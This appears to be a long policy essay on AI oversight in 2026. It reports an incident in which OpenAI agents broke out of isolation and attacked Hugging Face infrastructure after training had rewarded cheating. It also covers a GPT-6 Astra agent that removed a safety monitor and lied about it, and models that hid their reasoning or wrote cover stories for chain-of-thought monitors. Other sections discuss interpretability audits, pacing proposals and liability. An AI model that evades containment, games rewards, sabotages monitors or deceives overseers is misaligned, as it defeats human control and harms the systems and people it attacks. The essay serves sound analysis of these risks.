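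The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. The copies produced over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators sometimes noticed only much later. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. METR could not rule out that the copies had misled the investigators on purpose.

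METR did not establish how the behaviour arose in training, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave that question out. The investigators also could not run new experiments on the internal research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. OpenAI's own explanation is tentative. It found that similar cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had rewarded the cheating, which it says "may have contributed" to the behaviour. It believes the unauthorised messages came from training that taught agents to work in teams.

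The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants a fuller inquiry to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove its causes. METR thinks such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

OpenAI could have prevented much of the damage with ordinary precautions, even without a better theory of deep learning. Researchers have known for at least a decade that trained systems exploit badly designed scores. OpenAI had seen agents using a message board in late May but had not understood what it meant. Its monitoring of agents' reasoning did not cover these evaluations, and OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

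OpenAI later found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A test under one set of conditions therefore reveals little about how a model will behave under another. Researchers doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

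### Looking inside the model

Interpretability might supply some of the missing knowledge. Amodei compares its aim to a brain scan that would show whether a model tends to lie, seek power or fall for tricks. In April 2025 he announced Anthropic's goal that by 2027 interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems". He expected a sophisticated and dependable scan within five to ten years. He thought extremely capable AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, so by his estimates the scan could come too late.

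The main obstacle is that single neurons seldom correspond to single concepts. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts, and do so with these pairs of outputs:

- dog: (1, 0)
- loan: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Tuesday: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so its output alone gives little indication of which one is present. Researchers call this superposition. It lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons, as long as few of the concepts are active at once.

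A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It learns a long list of directions dᵢ and describes each output x of the original network as a sum of them with strengths fᵢ, which can't be negative. Training reduces the quantity

|x − Σfᵢdᵢ|² + λΣfᵢ

The first part measures how badly the description fits, and the second penalises descriptions that use many directions. The output (−0.5, 0.87) could be one unit of "loan", or two units of "loan" plus one each of "dog" and "Tuesday", which give the same sum. The penalty is λ for the first description and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first. Each direction the autoencoder finds is called a feature. Researchers, or another AI model, then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

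Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet in this way, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. Researchers can also change a feature's strength to test what it does. When Anthropic strengthened one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept talking about the bridge. Wang and colleagues began with 2.1 million features of GPT-4o and selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after harmful training. They then tested how strongly each of these affected misalignment and narrowed them to ten, including the toxic persona.

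Features can also be steps in a computation. When Anthropic's model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates one for "Texas", which helps to activate "Austin". Researchers call such a chain a circuit. A circuit is much closer to an explanation than a list of features, but by April 2025 researchers had traced only a small number, largely by hand.

### Can it find hidden faults?

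Anthropic has tested this with an auditing exercise. One team trained a model to exploit errors in how its answers were scored, and four other teams tried to discover the fault. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The exercise shows that access helps, but not how much of the benefit came from interpretability and how much from reading the training data.

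In a better test, researchers would plant different faults in dozens of capable models and leave others alone. Every team would get the same data, but only half the teams would get interpretability tools. If the teams with the tools found many more faults without raising more false alarms, the case for Amodei's scan would be much stronger. Planted faults may still be easier to find than accidental ones.

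The work on emergent misalignment is encouraging in this respect because nobody planted the toxic persona feature, and it sometimes revealed misalignment before ordinary tests did. Vetter and colleagues changed single features in other models, which produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent or returned misaligned models almost to normal. But *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. Developers who relied on one feature to detect misalignment could miss a model that had become misaligned in another way.

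Google DeepMind's interpretability team has lowered its expectations. In March 2025 it reported on an attempt to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of that activity fitted to labelled examples, detected them almost perfectly, even when the kind of request was unfamiliar. Detectors built from sparse autoencoder features did worse on unfamiliar kinds of request. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and in December 2025 it said it would concentrate on practical problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

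This seriously weakens the claim that features are the best tool for every job. But a linear probe needs examples of what it should detect, so it can't replace a method for finding faults that nobody has thought of. DeepMind has not abandoned such methods. VandeHei and Allen report that it released a large open set of interpretability tools in the same month, which it likened to a microscope.

They also quote Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic. He wrote in September 2026 that checking models for misalignment was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, for example from interpretability. He evidently did not think the 2027 goal was nearly met.

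An imperfect scan could still be useful. If one model in five has a dangerous hidden fault, and a scan finds 90 per cent of such faults without false alarms, a model that passes has about a 2.4 per cent chance of having one, down from 20 per cent. That is still too high for a system that could do irreversible damage.

### Trusting a record without an explanation

For much ordinary work, people can reasonably judge a model by its record without knowing how it works. A company that has used a model to sort 100,000 customer emails, and has checked the results, knows its error rate well enough to decide whether to keep using it. People already trust surgeons, pilots and taxi drivers because of their training and record, without knowing how their brains work. This comparison is the best argument against requiring an explanation before a system is used.

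A record of past results is also enough for some more demanding tasks. In a variant of their example, Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could show that it met their strict target in about 1.3 years. But the testers would need realistic inputs and the right answer to every test.

About 1.3 people die on American roads for every 100 million vehicle miles, so a fleet of driverless taxis would need to drive about 230 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is no higher. Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles without a human driver by the middle of 2025. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the company could compare injury rates far sooner. Its record is good evidence because the cars do the same job every day on real roads, though each major software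 update makes the older miles less relevant.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because examiners have long experience of other people, while developers have no such experience of a new model. Someone who drives well for 40 minutes in one town can almost certainly drive in the next, and learning to write bad code won't make them malicious. Unlike a driver's fault, a model's fault is also present in every copy.

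Even with familiar machines, people rarely rely on a track record alone when a failure would kill many people. Since testing can't show that aircraft software meets its target, regulators also require engineers to trace the program back to written requirements and review it. Nobody can trace and review the weights of a language model in this way. A developer can still restrict what a model may do without understanding it, just as banks require a second signature on a large transfer even from an employee they have trusted for years. But OpenAI restricted its agents by isolating them, and the agents got around the isolation.

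## The view that further progress should wait for understanding

Developers could put off building a more capable model until they can explain the current one, test it for every situation and be sure of containing it. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month halt to training any model more capable than GPT-4, but no leading developer agreed. In 2026 similar proposals came from inside the industry. Employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI put forward their own plans in the autumn.

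### What developers would do with the time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good idea of what developers would do with the extra time. The chatbots of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers had little to study. Current models do show faults such as deception. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

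He wants to slow down now because AI has begun to speed up AI development, and because of the Hugging Face break-in. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He doesn't derive this forecast from data, but the break-in shows that the faults are real.

The argument depends on how fast understanding advances compared with capability. Suppose researchers need nine months to find a model's main faults, but a new model replaces it after four. They never finish examining a model before it is replaced, and some of what they learned doesn't apply to the new one. If new models came every nine months, researchers would have just enough time to examine each one.

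A delay might not lead to understanding, since theorists have been looking for a general explanation of deep learning for a decade. A developer could check by repeating Anthropic's exercise, in which auditors look for planted faults, on its newest model before and after a delay. If the auditors didn't find more faults the second time, the delay would have achieved little apart from better security.

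### Amodei's speed limit

In September Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of progress, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for a law.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the proposed regulations. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally, or selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and audit the companies, and evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's. The authorities could block training or use if the risk was unacceptable or the model's safeguards didn't match its capabilities.

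The law would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people. If a company has to wait w days and then needs g days to develop a new model with the help of the current one, it can produce at most 365/(w + g) generations a year.

| Days to develop the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
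|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 52.1 | 17.4 | 4.5 |

The table exaggerates the delay, because older models could go on helping during the wait, but it shows why Amodei chose this rule. A 75-day wait would reduce progress by about a third at a company that needs 120 days, and by over 90 per cent at one that has automated nearly everything. People would have at least 75 days to study each generation, however fast the machines became.

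Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with an exemption for safety research. The legal version would need to define "much more capable" carefully, because a company might otherwise reach the same level through several small updates that never trigger the wait.

Critics disagree about where the plan is weakest. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, fears that companies could game the risk reports and that audits would be ineffective. By contrast, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei doesn't say how to control the officials who could block a model, and that large companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. Both could be right, since a regulator may be lenient with the companies it knows and hard on newcomers.

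### Common limits on capability

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers promise not to go past common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, Reuters reported. Later limits would have their own milestones.

According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, his example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Such a monitor is typically a second model that reads the reasoning steps an AI writes before it answers, and raises an alarm if they mention, say, cheating on a test. It fails if the AI reasons without writing the steps down, or writes misleading ones. Reaching the milestone therefore requires much less than a theory of deep learning. A developer could do it with a reliable way of noticing bad behaviour, and still not know why training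 produced that behaviour.

Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit in his plan should be or when it should begin, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that nobody has settled how to measure the milestone or who would verify it. Microsoft has published a comparable score and supports the openness, but neither commits it to a limit. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had agreed to the proposal.

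Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's outline. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they no longer understood it. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

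Amodei would rely on the law, while OpenAI would rely on an agreement between developers. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes this as the central difference between their proposals. OpenAI doesn't say what would happen to a company that broke the agreement, whereas under Amodei's plan a regulator could stop an offending company's training run.

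### Safety cases

OpenAI has also called for safety cases before large training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, the developer of a coding agent might claim that the agent can't reach the internet, and support the claim by listing every possible route and giving test results for each. Other experts then try to find flaws in the argument. Pachocki wants developers to agree on standards for this kind of scrutiny, which would take place before anyone uses a model.

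Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. A safety case requires engineers to write down their assumptions, but these can still be wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although engineers had recently finished a safety case for the aircraft. An official review found that they had missed the danger, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

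A safety case for a language model would have a weaker foundation. The Nimrod's engineers could trace its fuel pipes, although they did it badly, whereas a model's developer has nothing equivalent to trace. Most of the evidence would have to come from tests and from restrictions around the model. A safety case would therefore be more convincing for a narrow use, such as sorting emails without internet access, than for continuing to train an agent whose future abilities nobody knows.

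### Perplexity as a yardstick

A common limit needs a number that means the same thing in every company. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists the weaknesses that Pachocki himself sees in perplexity, starting with the difficulty of comparing companies that use different test texts and training data. One part of this is easy to fix. To remove the effect of how each company splits text into tokens, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing by the length of the text:

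bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

If a model's total loss on a file of 4,000 bytes is 1,000, the result is 0.36, no matter how the program splits the file. The companies would still have to use the same text. OpenAI's figures come from its private code, so outsiders can't check them. If OpenAI published the code, other developers' models might train on it, and their scores would improve without any gain in ability.

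Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either, so a given limit could permit a large improvement or a small one. Suppose the best model has a loss of 0.76 and the companies set a limit of 0.70. If the lowest possible loss is 0.60, reaching the limit removes 38 per cent of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.30, reaching the limit removes only 13 per cent.

The objection that perplexity misses some gains is more serious. Since OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover that progress, and he hasn't said what they are.

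A limit on perplexity does have an advantage over the usual limit on computation, because it doesn't weaken as training becomes more efficient. Suppose that each year researchers cut the computation needed to reach a given perplexity to a third. After two years, a model trained just under a fixed limit on computation would be as good as one that would originally have needed nine times as much. thezvi quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, prefers perplexity for this reason. Perplexity could therefore serve as one of several alarms, but not as the only limit.

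### Stopping altogether, or not slowing at all

Some people consider all of these plans too weak. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that some insiders want the companies to stop training new models. A researcher told her that models smarter than people will be able to trick them, and that many current safety methods would then stop working. If this is right, a developer can't safely continue until the last milestone, because the first dangerous model may also pass the tests.

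Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Marcus (2026), in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, asks companies to take the more immediate step of withdrawing agents with internet access until they have adequate safety measures. He has also long argued for scientific panels that would review models as regulators review drugs. Withdrawing the agents would target the route by which agents have done most of their damage so far, but it would not restrict training.

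Amodei calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are very large, and AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe AI is possible or how he would find out he was wrong, and asks whether he would favour a pause that included China. This is the right question, because fear of China is no reason to oppose a pause that China joins.

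The US and Chinese governments have both rejected a slowdown. Trump replied to Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and to keep China out of global AI governance. The complaint has some basis, because Amodei wants to combine slower development with tighter restrictions on chip exports (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

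He needs those restrictions because he hopes to gain a year or two, but estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, American companies that waited two years would fall behind. They could keep the lead if they waited only a few months, which is enough time for better security and more testing but probably not for a new science of deep learning.

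It is also uncertain whether companies at home would slow down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Companies might also slow only their public releases. After the September essay, Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that did this would still use its strongest models to help build their successors. Amodei's rules would cover that use, but a rule about public release would not.

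### What companies did when waiting had a price

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. It dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No pause under the old pledge had become public, so nobody learned whether Anthropic would have kept it when doing so required a large sacrifice. The change suggests that the company no longer trusted itself to keep such a promise alone, or no longer wanted to.

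Yet both companies held back some of their work several times in the following months. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning in August. Anthropic announced its own pause at the end of that month.

| 2026 | What the company held back | Trigger | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models due for release | Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks; largest planned run held until 28 August | No figure published |
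| August | Anthropic: higher-risk training environments and outside cyber tests | Followed break-ins by its own models | Several weeks | No figure published |
| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent got round network restrictions | Probably under eight weeks | "Real competitive cost", no figure |
| September | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions | Cancelled; successor released after 50 days | Sales of one model |
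| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident | At least six weeks | A later model |

(OpenAI gave no end date for its September pause, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and must have resumed evaluation by then.)

As far as the public record shows, each company made these decisions itself and could have reversed them at any time. OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But cancelling the model didn't keep similar faults from reaching customers. Nine days later, OpenAI announced the worldwide rollout of GPT-6, and in October it disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

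Anthropic's decision to move the start of pretraining from November to January is the best test, because no accident forced it. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was moving over 100 more employees to safety work. It also began to assess, before adopting major new training methods, whether they would make models harder to monitor. This practice is a small example of letting a technical advance wait until someone understands one of its effects.

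Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial, and the pace of development partly supports him. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A six-week delay therefore postpones about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

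The commercial cost looks modest so far. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't see it as a disaster, though other news may have moved the price. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, points out that the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month. The company can also use chips that it doesn't use for pretraining to serve customers, whose demand had exceeded its capacity in the previous quarter.

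Anthropic had told investors that its call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", so the delay went further than it had committed to. Anthropic says it will wait longer if its safety work is unfinished in January. A second delay while rivals release stronger models would be much better evidence of restraint than the first.

These episodes are evidence against the most pessimistic version of the race model, in which a company with a narrow lead gives up most of its precautions. But companies have accepted only delays of weeks, usually after a fault had become obvious and while they had other models to sell, and none has yet given up a large share of its market.

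### The employees' warnings

On 24 November Mills reported, from more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models were safe to release. The models had become difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or wrote "cover story" versions of it for the monitors. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only or to train them at all. Some feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

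OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and pointed to the pretraining delay. Neither company denied the report's main claims in its reply.

The sources are anonymous, two dozen people can't speak for companies with thousands of employees, and their fears don't establish how likely a disaster is. But they know the models better than outsiders do, and most of them probably own shares or options that would lose value if the companies stopped releasing models. This gives them a financial reason to stay quiet, which makes their warnings more credible than an advertisement for powerful technology would be.

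### Making delay cheaper or recklessness dearer

Liability could give companies a reason to wait that lasts even if their leaders change their minds or leave. Amodei wants to keep existing liability alongside new regulation, and argues that a company that follows the rules should still pay for harm caused by carelessness. Victims would still have to prove their case. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove one.

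There is no evidence yet of how liability affects AI companies, and evidence from other industries is mixed. In 1994 the United States ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents in small aircraft over 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that aircraft became less likely to crash after passing that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. Liability therefore works best where the manufacturer controls the risk. People harmed by an AI agent they never used can't prevent the harm by taking more care, so the argument for making developers pay is stronger in their case.

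Governments could also make insurance compulsory. American nuclear operators must carry it, and after a serious accident all of them must contribute to the compensation, up to a total of more than 16 billion dollars. Each operator can therefore lose money if another is careless. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Unplanned shutdowns fell sharply over the next two decades, though stricter federal rules probably helped.

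AI developers have no comparable duty, and some insurers are becoming less willing to cover the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A duty to insure would currently amount to a ban for any developer that couldn't find cover. Supporters of a pause might welcome this, but a government that wanted slower progress rather than a ban would first have to create a shared fund.

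Audits could replace some of the trust that companies now ask for. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require an outside audit. The maximum fine is a million dollars per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate the most capable models itself and require a company to withdraw one from the European market. This power may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use.

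It matters who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories instead got an auditor chosen at random, paid from a common fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories polluted less. Under the White House accord, AI companies hire their own auditors, the arrangement that led to more false reports in Gujarat.

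Congress could change that by passing a bill, though Trump could veto it. Legislation has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), but Democrats have joined calls for a bill and take control of both chambers in January 2027.

A verified agreement would address the fear that rivals won't wait. Companies can't simply sign one, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree about their products, and Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. The history of arms control between states shows what verification adds. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under a 1987 treaty with on-site inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after signing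 it.

Inspectors would need to measure the speed of AI development, which is harder than counting missiles. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that they could, since its researchers used internal data and interviews to detect a doubling in the pace of development. The researchers had access to this information because Anthropic invited them. thezvi notes that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has given evaluators less access than it promised, partly to protect trade secrets, and no Chinese developer has offered any.
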